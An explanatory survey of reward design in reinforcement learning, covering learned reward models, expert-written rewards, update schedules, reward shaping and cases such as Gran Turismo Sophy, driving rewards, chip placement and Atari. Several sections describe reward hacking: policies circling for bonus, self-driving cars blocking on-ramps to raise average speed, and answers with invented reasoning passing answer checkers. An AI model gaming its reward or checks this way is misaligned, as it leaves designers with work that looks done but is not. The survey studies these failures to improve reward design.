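# Learned Reward Models and Expert-Designed Reward Functions, Fixed or Updated During Training

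## Where a reward comes from and when it may change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Go program AlphaGo was trained with this method, and AI companies use it to turn raw language models into chatbots and to improve the models' mathematical reasoning.

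The reward can come from a rule that experts write or from a neural network trained on human judgements. Either kind can stay fixed or change during training. These choices affect how stable training is and how easily the system finds ways to score well without doing the intended task.

### The policy and its reward

The system being trained is called the *policy*. In each situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response.

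In a standard test task, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for this task as a combination of a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Suppose standing still earns 1 point per time step and walking earns 2.5. Before training, the robot twitches at random. Some twitches happen to move it forward and earn more, and the algorithm makes those twitches more likely.

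The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the expected sum of all rewards, in which a discount factor γ (below 1) shrinks the later ones:

return = expected value of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks forever at 2.5 points per step has a return of 25. A robot that lunges forward for 6 points and then falls, which ends the attempt, has a return of 6. Walking has the higher return, even though its first step earns less.

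### Two sources of reward

The walking reward is an *expert-designed reward function*, a formula or program that turns behaviour into a number. A *checker* is another example. It is a program that tests an output against a rule, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a unit test on code. Such rewards take little computation, and people can read them. But many aims are hard to express as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write that aim in terms of the robot's sensors. A formula can also leave something out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells a case from 1998 in which a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal. The policy rode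 in circles and collected the bonus over and over.

The alternative is a *learned reward model*, a neural network that predicts how good people would find a behaviour. People usually compare two behaviours and pick the better one, which Christiano and colleagues found easier in some domains than giving an absolute score. The network saves labour because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can watch. Christiano and colleagues had people judge pairs of clips one to two seconds long, covering less than 1% of the policy's experience, and the network scored the rest. Today a language model often makes the comparisons instead of people, and the reward then inherits that model's biases.

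### From comparisons to numbers

A training algorithm needs numbers, and comparisons are not numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every behaviour has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B)

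Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the same way, the difference in Elo points between two chess players predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the network, the algorithm uses it to score both behaviours in each comparison. The formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability for the behaviour the person chose, and the penalty (the *loss*) is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 if the network scored the chosen behaviour 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, which lowers the predicted probability for a gap of 2 from 88% to 84%.

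When a reward model is learned from comparisons, the loss depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 7 and 5 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 107 and 105, so the zero point is arbitrary. For language models, each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. A reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device", in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that even differences in score are meaningful only between items that comparisons connect. For example, data that compare poems only with poems give no basis for ranking a poem against a computer program.

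Whether the arbitrary zero matters depends on the task. It doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, because adding a constant to every response's reward doesn't change their order. But subtracting 3 from the walking robot's reward at every step means that walking earns −0.5 per step for ever, so the lunge-and-fall becomes the better plan, even though comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same. Researchers therefore fix the zero by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the starting policy scored zero on average.

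### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The policy trains on the *proxy reward*. People judge the result by the *gold reward*, a more trusted measure. Ideally the gold reward is careful human evaluation, but human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human evaluators and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

Programmed checkers are proxies, just as learned reward models are. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that both share the weakness of reducing a complex aim to a narrow score. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

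*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that if the policy may be any probabilistic rule, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but the theorem does not show whether a given training run will produce the hack.

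*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In the paper's example, a traffic simulation used average speed as the reward, and the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Cars on the ramps stood still, but highway traffic flowed freely and the average speed rose.

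*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy does get better at the proxy, but these gains no longer bring it closer to the goal.

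Why should the gold reward fall, though, and not just level off? Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Selecting for high proxy scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and the share of each gain that is real equals

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so the gold reward would keep rising indefinitely. In the experiments it peaked and then dropped, so plain noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. The rise and fall followed a curve regular enough to fit with a short formula.

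### The KL penalty

Researchers measure how far a policy has moved by the *KL distance* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀. This is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over many responses y that the trained policy produces to prompts x, measured in nats. At a distance of 1 nat, the trained policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as likely under it as under the starting policy. Sampling four responses from the starting policy and keeping the best one corresponds to 0.6 nats, and keeping the best of a thousand corresponds to about 6.

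Most training of language models on learned rewards subtracts this distance from the reward. The policy maximises

expected value of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the setting that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a move of 20 nats costs 1 point of reward. It pays only if it gains at least that point, the same gap that predicts a 73% preference.

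Sources disagree on what the penalty achieves. Gao and colleagues varied β and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Lambert says a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues suspect their result is sensitive to training settings, so it seems unwise to rely on either view.

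### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

A learned reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data, which usually come from the starting policy. People compare these responses, and the network is fitted to their comparisons as closely as possible. As Ackermann and colleagues explain, the policy produces different responses later in training (*distribution shift*), and the network that would best match human preferences on the new responses is generally a different one. If the network is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses would not solve this, because the network would still be fitted to those responses.

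They show this in a two-dimensional task. The policy picks a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. At first the network ranked pairs of the policy's points well. As the policy moved, the rankings quickly got worse, and the policy's true reward rose for a while and then fell. Refitting the network for the policy's new position made it accurate there again, and after three such stages the policy was close to the best possible.

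The refitting needed no new comparisons. It gave more weight to the old ones that resembled the current policy's outputs. In a summarisation task with a billion-parameter language model, three stages raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference from 63% to 74%. Only part of this gain came from a better reward. In a separate single run, ordinary training reached 59.6%, keeping the old reward model but measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

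The severity of the shift also varies. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model using a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. As the policy's answers changed during training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below their true accuracy, measured against the answer key. This was a mild test because the run lasted only 100 steps and used questions with definite answers.

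### Why a changing reward is a moving target

The obvious remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes, but this causes another problem. Many algorithms compare each reward with a running estimate of what the policy usually earns, and reinforce responses that beat the estimate. Just after an update, the estimate still reflects the old reward model. Suppose the new model agrees with the old one on every comparison but scores every response 3 points higher, which is possible because the zero point is arbitrary. The algorithm then overrates every response, good or bad, by 3 points until the estimate catches up. Ackermann and colleagues discard the estimate each time they change the reward model. They got worse results when they changed the model more often, probably because the new estimates were poor.

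When an algorithm reuses stored experience, the stored steps carry scores from earlier versions of the reward, a further problem that *PEBBLE* (2021) describes. Remedies include rescoring old experience and slowing the reward's changes.

The policy's outputs also determine which data the next reward model is trained on, which creates a feedback loop. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and the reward model can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

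### Three schedules

A *fixed* reward does not change during a training run, so the policy can exploit any flaw in it throughout the run.

*Retraining in rounds* means pausing policy training, collecting new judgements on the policy's current outputs, refitting the reward model, and then resuming training. The reward model stays fixed within each round.

In *joint training*, the reward model and the policy update continually in the same run. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the policy practised while people compared its latest clips and the reward model was refitted to their answers. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the policy alongside a language model that judges each of the policy's steps as good or bad. It also changes the tasks during training, using another language model to rewrite them to be easier or harder.

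Experts can also revise a reward formula, so the source of a reward and its update schedule are separate choices. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) revises a weighted sum of hand-written terms over five rounds. A language model proposes the weights, an agent trains to convergence on them, and the language model then uses the agent's performance statistics to propose new weights.

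Written rewards can also change within a run, often through a bonus that helps early on and then fades, but the designer has to fade it carefully. Bahrpeyma describes a known fix for the bicycle's circling. The designer gives each position a potential Φ that rises towards the goal, and adds the bonus γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position) to the reward. Moving towards the goal then earns reward, moving away loses the same amount (apart from the discount), and a full circle earns nothing. This bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged, provided Φ is fixed. But if the designer fades the bonus by multiplying it by a shrinking weight, circling earns reward again. For example, a rider who approaches the goal at full weight and retreats at half weight gains 10 points and loses only 5. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to put the weight inside the potential, so that each step subtracts the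 old position's potential at its old weight and adds the new position's potential at its new weight.

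## Rewards written by experts: racing, driving and chip placement

Gran Turismo Sophy is a policy that drives cars in Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game for the PlayStation. In 2021 it won a head-to-head competition against four of the world's best players. Experts wrote its reward function, and *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how they expanded it as they moved from solo laps to races.

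### A champion's reward, term by term

For solo laps, the main reward term is progress, the distance the car has covered since its last decision a tenth of a second earlier. According to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer*, the game measures this distance along the centreline of the track. A car that cuts a corner covers the same stretch of centreline in less time, so the team added a penalty for leaving the track, along with penalties for hitting a wall and losing traction. In a test without the off-track penalty, the share of laps within the boundaries fell from 98% to 90%, and lap times rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds.

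With these terms, the policy could get round the track after a few hours of training, and after a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. But rewarding progress was not enough for racing against opponents, because the policy learned to follow a fast car, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. So the team added a passing reward, proportional to the ground gained on each nearby opponent. Losing ground brings an equal penalty, so a car can't gain reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking.

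The collision penalty was the hardest part of the reward to write. Racing rules penalise the driver at fault, and human stewards decide who that is, but the game detects only that two cars touched. Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas for blame. The more accurately they tried to model it, the more aggressive the resulting policies seemed to stewards and test drivers, perhaps because a policy received no penalty for contact that the formula didn't count as its fault. For the final races they penalised every collision, regardless of fault, and added an extra penalty if the contact was probably unacceptable.

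The reward has changed since. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, list the terms of a later version:

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Progress | Pays for distance along the centreline |
| Off course | Charges for the time any tyre spends off the track |
| Wall | Charges for hitting a wall |
| Collision at fault | Charges the square of the speed difference if the car seems to be at fault |
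| Any collision | Charges for every contact with another car |
| Passing | Pays for ground gained on nearby opponents and charges for ground lost |
| Steering change | Charges for large, sudden turns of the wheel |
| Steering history | Charges for frequent changes of direction |

Because the speed difference is squared, hitting a car at a difference of 10 metres per second is penalised 100 times as heavily as hitting one at 1 metre per second. The total reward is a weighted sum, and the weights set, for example, how much progress makes up for one collision. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers balanced the terms over a long period of trial and adjustment.

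### A language model as reward designer

Ma and colleagues tried to automate that work. Their system starts from one sentence, which asks for an agent that wins races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. It then runs four rounds of the following steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o) writes ten reward functions as code, each a weighted sum of simple terms. It sees a list of the game's variables but not the game's code. If a function crashes on random inputs, the model gets the error message and tries again.
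2. A filter keeps the five functions that agree best with the preferences collected in earlier rounds.
3. The system trains one agent on each of the five.
4. A model that can read video (GPT-4.1) compares the agents in all ten possible pairs, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best agent and describes its faults. The description goes to the language model together with that agent's reward function and training record.

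The reward stays fixed while each agent trains and changes only between rounds. Each round starts new agents from scratch, though they reuse some recorded driving from the previous winner. After the last round, the system trains with the winning reward for five times as long.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times and compared the resulting agents with Sophy in four-lap races in which each agent started last, behind 19 cars driven by the game. If an agent spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents, they scored it as finishing last.

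| | Within Sophy's limits | Better average finish than Sophy | Best agent's distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, no filter or ranking | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Language model's comments replace the person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| Sophy (expert-designed reward) | – | – | 318 m |

The system beat the experts' reward only three times in ten. It also still needs human comments. Without them, most agents broke the limits on collisions and leaving the track, even though the video model's preferences matched those of human judges 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which the judges matched each other.

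All 200 functions that Ma and colleagues analysed contained terms for progress, track limits and collisions, as Sophy's reward does, so the language model did not discover a new kind of reward. Much of the difference between runs came from the weights. When Ma and colleagues changed only the weights in the final rewards of two poor runs, they could match the best run's reward almost perfectly on a set of recorded laps. Retraining on the adjusted rewards improved the finishing places, but in one case the agent collided more than the best run's agent, so rewards that nearly match on recorded laps can still train agents that drive differently.

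### Driving rewards that favour a crash over a parked car

A road car should avoid the kind of contact that a racing game tolerates. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the rewards in detail, mostly by corresponding with the designers. They then asked how each reward would score a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and how it would score a car that stays parked.

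Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of those scored crashing higher than staying parked. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, shows how this happens with a simple example. A car that earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for crashing on the next gets a total of +3, while a parked car gets 0.

A reward can pass this test and still be far too lenient, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked. With a reward of +1 per kilometre and −50 per crash, a car that crashes every 50 km earns 50 points and loses 50, so it scores zero, the same as a parked car. A car that crashes every 60 km gains a net 10 points over that distance, so it scores higher by driving.

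Their method gives the same answer from whole trips. Suppose a trip is 10 km long. A successful trip scores 10, and a trip with a crash halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the car breaks even with a parked one when

10p − 45(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 45/55, or 82%. That is 4.5 successful trips for each crash. Adding the half trip before the crash makes five trips, or 50 km. To demand 500,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to set the penalty at 500,000 points.

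Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. The crash rate for those drivers is a rough estimate from accident statistics. The comparison is unfair for one of the rewards, which came from a racing game, but the other eight were for ordinary driving.

A designer may set such low crash penalties so that the policy keeps driving and gathers experience. Under the illustrative reward, a beginner that crashes every kilometre loses 49 points per kilometre, and the quickest way for it to improve its score is to stop driving. Knox and colleagues reply that lowering the penalty for this reason confuses defining the task with helping the policy learn it. They suggest starting from a more competent policy, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving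 improves.

Knox and colleagues found the same mixture elsewhere. At least 13 of the 19 reward functions encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding only good outcomes. This is called *reward shaping*. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied ten reward functions closely, including eight of these 13. None of the eight publications separated the shaping from the true reward.

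### Experts tuning by trial and error

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error, which meant training an agent, watching it, adjusting the reward and repeating. This method can help designers catch loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones in the published rewards, and they suspect that designers had already noticed and removed them. But the designer sees only how the reward works with one algorithm and one group of settings.

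In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

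Booth and colleagues let each number in the reward take one of nine values and excluded combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained agents on each reward under several settings of a standard algorithm, including different values of the discount factor γ. How well a reward worked at one setting barely predicted how well it worked at another. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward gave agents about 47 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.8, but only about 6 at γ = 0.99.

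They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had *overfitted*, meaning that one of their discarded rewards clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is generous, since a lead of four steps without hunger per 200-step episode was enough. Some losses were much larger. One participant gave up a reward that produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode for one that produced 0.2 with the same algorithm.

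A more basic error was also common. When food and water were in opposite corners, even a perfect algorithm would have learned the wrong behaviour from 53% of the submitted rewards. Booth and colleagues traced this mainly to the way people chose the numbers. Most participants (83%) based them on how good each state was in itself. One gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because an algorithm adds up rewards over time, the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step.

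The participants also did not need to shape the reward. Each available algorithm could learn from a reward given only for not being hungry, yet 97% of the participants added to it.

### Checking a reward before training

The driving audit suggests a cheaper test than training an agent: ask people which of two behaviours is better, and see whether the reward agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a number, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A trajectory is a record of one attempt at the task. For each pair that a person has ranked, the method computes the two returns and checks whether the reward gives the same order. If there are no ties,

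coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. (The full formula also corrects for ties.)

Suppose a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The comparison can include gambles, such as a car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A person would probably rank the successful drive first, then the parked car, the gamble and the crash. Ranking by expected return places the gamble above the parked car. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the designer lowers the return for a crash to −100, the gamble's expected return falls to −1 and the coefficient rises to 1.

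In Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All of them watched 15 pairs of landings, knew which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and saw the returns their current weights gave to both. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five, but these estimates are very rough because so few people took part (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Those who saw the coefficient also rated their mental workload about 30% lower, although they adjusted the weights almost as often (44 times on average, against 50).

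The coefficient also needs enough comparisons. The Gran Turismo system's filter used a simplified version of it, and Ma and colleagues found that the filter's scores clearly beat guessing only with about 100 preferences, while each of their runs collected at most 40. The filter therefore probably contributed little, and the full system's advantage over writing a single reward per round came mostly from training five agents and picking the best.

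Once people have supplied the comparisons, an algorithm can do the tuning. The 2026 study replaced the count of agreements with a smooth curve and trained a reward model to maximise it. A comparison that the model gets wrong by 10 points adds about 10 to the usual loss but at most 2 to the new one, so a few mislabelled pairs do less damage. In Gran Turismo, models trained this way captured distinct driving styles better than models trained with the usual loss.

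### Chip placement: a written and a learned reward compared

Unlike racing experts, chip designers often can't name most of what they want, but they can show finished work. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to compare rewards directly. The task is to place a chip's large blocks, such as memory, one after another on a grid, before the small logic cells and wiring are added. MaskPlace, an established method, uses a written reward that favors short wires between the blocks. Chen and colleagues kept its network and training process and replaced only the reward.

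They started from 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single chip, treated each one as a sequence of placements, and learned two alternative rewards from them. To learn from *demonstrations*, an algorithm looked for a reward under which the expert's whole sequence of choices scores well. To learn from *preferences*, the network was trained to score the expert's position for each block above a random legal one, using the same formula as for human comparisons. Both rewards stayed fixed while the policy trained.

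The table shows results for the chip that supplied the layouts, except in the second row, which shows a test of the rewards on a different chip. Overflow is the share of wiring that exceeds the available space, and total lateness is the sum of the times by which signals miss their deadlines.

| | Written wire-length reward | Learned from demonstrations | Learned from preferences | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
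| Expert's position gets the top score | 12% | 78% | 100% | – |
| The same on an unseen chip | 14% | 38% | 9% | – |
| Final wire length (m) | 139.4 | 121.5 | 132.8 | 108.5 |
| Horizontal overflow | 4.61% | 0.17% | 5.01% | 0.28% |
| Total lateness (100,000 ns) | 3.15 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

The written proxy did not measure congestion or timing. Here, optimizing it did not even produce short wires, probably because it counted only the connections between large blocks. On a chip from another collection, the policy did achieve the proxy's aim of short wires, with 7.2 m against the experts' 7.7 m, but the chip was slower, with a total lateness of 3,760 ns against the experts' 2,767 ns.

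The reward learned from preferences had a different weakness. It recognised every expert placement on the chip it had learned from but only 9% on the unseen chip, the same as a random scorer. Expert positions may be so easy to tell from random ones that the network learned the particular chip instead of the principles of good layout. On five unseen chips from the other collection, the learned reward ranked below the written reward for wire length, overflow and violations of manufacturing rules, and above it only for total lateness.

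The reward learned from demonstrations carried over to unseen chips better than the written reward. On all seven unseen chips in the first collection, it gave shorter wires, by 9% on average, and less horizontal overflow. On three of the seven, however, the latest signal arrived later than under the written reward. With demonstrations, experts did not have to write down their knowledge, but the results still depended on what the demonstrations covered.

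A designer can also add a learned reward to a written one. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot on a written reward for reaching its destination safely. They then added, at one fifth of full weight, a fixed reward model learned from 350 human comparisons. The success rate across four test scenes rose from 67.5% to 77.5%.

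### Changing a written reward during training

The rewards described so far stay fixed during each training run. Changing a reward partway through usually changes which policy is best. In the driving example, a car that crashes every 20 km scores higher than a parked car if the crash penalty is 5 points, but lower if it is 50. Raising the penalty gradually, as Knox and colleagues propose, is safe only if the penalty reaches its true value and training continues long enough afterwards. If training stops too early, the policy will still be adapted to a lower penalty.

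Some changes to the reward preserve the best policy from the start. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does so because it scales all returns by the same factor. Adding *potential-based shaping*, the bonus that stopped the bicycle from circling for reward, also preserves the best policy, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed with a short proof in 1999.

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the situations that the policy passes through. With Φ as the potential, the bonus for the first step is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). In the return, each later bonus shrinks by another factor of γ, so the bonuses add up to

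[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a final term γᵀΦ(s_T), where T is the number of steps. If the task goes on for ever, the final term shrinks to nothing, provided that the potential stays within bounds. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential to zero at the end. Either way,

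return with bonus = original return − Φ(s₀)

Since s₀ is the situation before the policy acts, every policy that starts there loses the same amount, and their order stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues proved in 2025 that the bonus preserves the order of all behaviours with the same starting conditions, not only which one is best. It therefore also leaves the trajectory alignment coefficient unchanged, as long as the behaviours in each comparison start alike.

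Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to changing potentials in 2012. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ for the potential at successive times. The bonus for the step at time t is now

γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

and the sum begins

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + [γ²Φ₂(s₂) − γΦ₁(s₁)] + …

The terms cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀). The potential can change for any reason, whether on a schedule or because the designer has a better estimate, as long as a situation's potential is the same when the policy leaves it as when the policy arrived.

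Suppose a designer fades the potential with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and sets it to zero when the episode ends, and that there is no discounting. One route leads towards the goal through situations with unweighted potentials of 2, 6 and 10, while another leads away from it through situations with potentials of 2, 1 and 0.

| | Weighted potentials | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 2, 3, 2.5, 0 | +1, −0.5, −2.5 | −2 |
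| Away from the goal | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 | −1.5, −0.5, 0 | −2 |

Both routes lose 2 points, which is the potential at the start. If the designer had applied the weights to the ordinary bonuses, the totals would have been +3.5 and −1.5, giving one route a 5-point advantage unrelated to the task.

Collision penalties don't cancel in this way, and they shouldn't, because avoiding collisions is part of what the designer wants. Potentials are suitable for hints about how to learn the task, but penalties are better adjusted by temporarily changing their weight. The proof also covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. Bahrpeyma notes that theory gives little guidance on how a changing bonus interacts with neural networks and stored experience, which current training usually relies on.

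## Atari games and simulated robots: learned or built-in, frozen or live

Video games and robot simulators come with a built-in reward, such as the game score. Researchers can hide it from the policy, train on a learned reward instead, and use the hidden reward as the gold reward. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did it with nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Both teams compared learned rewards with built-in ones and tested freezing the reward model while the policy kept training.

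To hide the reward, both teams blacked out the score on the screen. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the goal. For example, if an attempt ends whenever a robot falls over, the policy can learn to avoid falling without any comparisons.

### Acting, labelling and refitting

In the 2017 experiment, three processes ran at the same time:

1. **Acting.** The policy plays and trains on the scores that the current reward model gives to each step.
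2. **Labelling.** A program picks pairs of short clips from the policy's play. A person chooses the clip in which better things happen, or calls a tie. If the person can't tell, the program discards the pair.
3. **Refitting.** The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far and passes its new settings to the first process.

The three processes run asynchronously. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The labelling program prioritised pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

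Ibarz and colleagues instead alternated between training the policy and training the reward model. In each of 500 cycles, the policy practised for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward, and then the reward model trained on the new comparisons. These are technically very short rounds, but the reward model still changed hundreds of times in a run. When people did the labelling, new comparisons arrived only about every six hours, or once in 12 cycles. The team also first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player.

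### Learned rewards against built-in ones

For most of their runs, both teams replaced the person with a program that preferred whichever of two clips had the higher hidden reward. With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the built-in reward in all eight robot tasks, though training on the learned reward was less stable and varied more between runs. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better than the built-in one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives the policy earlier feedback.

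Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, training on the learned reward worked as well or nearly as well as training on the game score in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout it never worked as well, although the policies improved a lot.

The 2018 experiment gives a broader comparison. Both policies in the table first learned from the same expert recordings. One then trained on the game's score, and the other on a reward model fitted to simulated comparisons.

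| Game | Learned reward | Game's own score as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The built-in reward did better in seven of the nine games. It also provided far more information, since the comparisons covered less than 1% of the policy's experience and showed only which clip was better, not by how much. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100, so the network can learn the size of the difference only through chains of comparisons with clips in between. In Seaquest, a submarine earns large bonuses for collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. The policy never learned to surface, partly because the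 comparisons didn't convey how much more surfacing was worth than shooting enemies.

#### When human labels helped and when they hurt

Human labels usually did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, but on some tasks they did clearly better or clearly worse. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to move forward, Christiano and colleagues told labellers to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The resulting policy clearly beat those trained on simulated labels. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely discovers what earns points. Labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels beat one that the same algorithm trained on the game score. However, each of these results with human labels comes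 from a single run.

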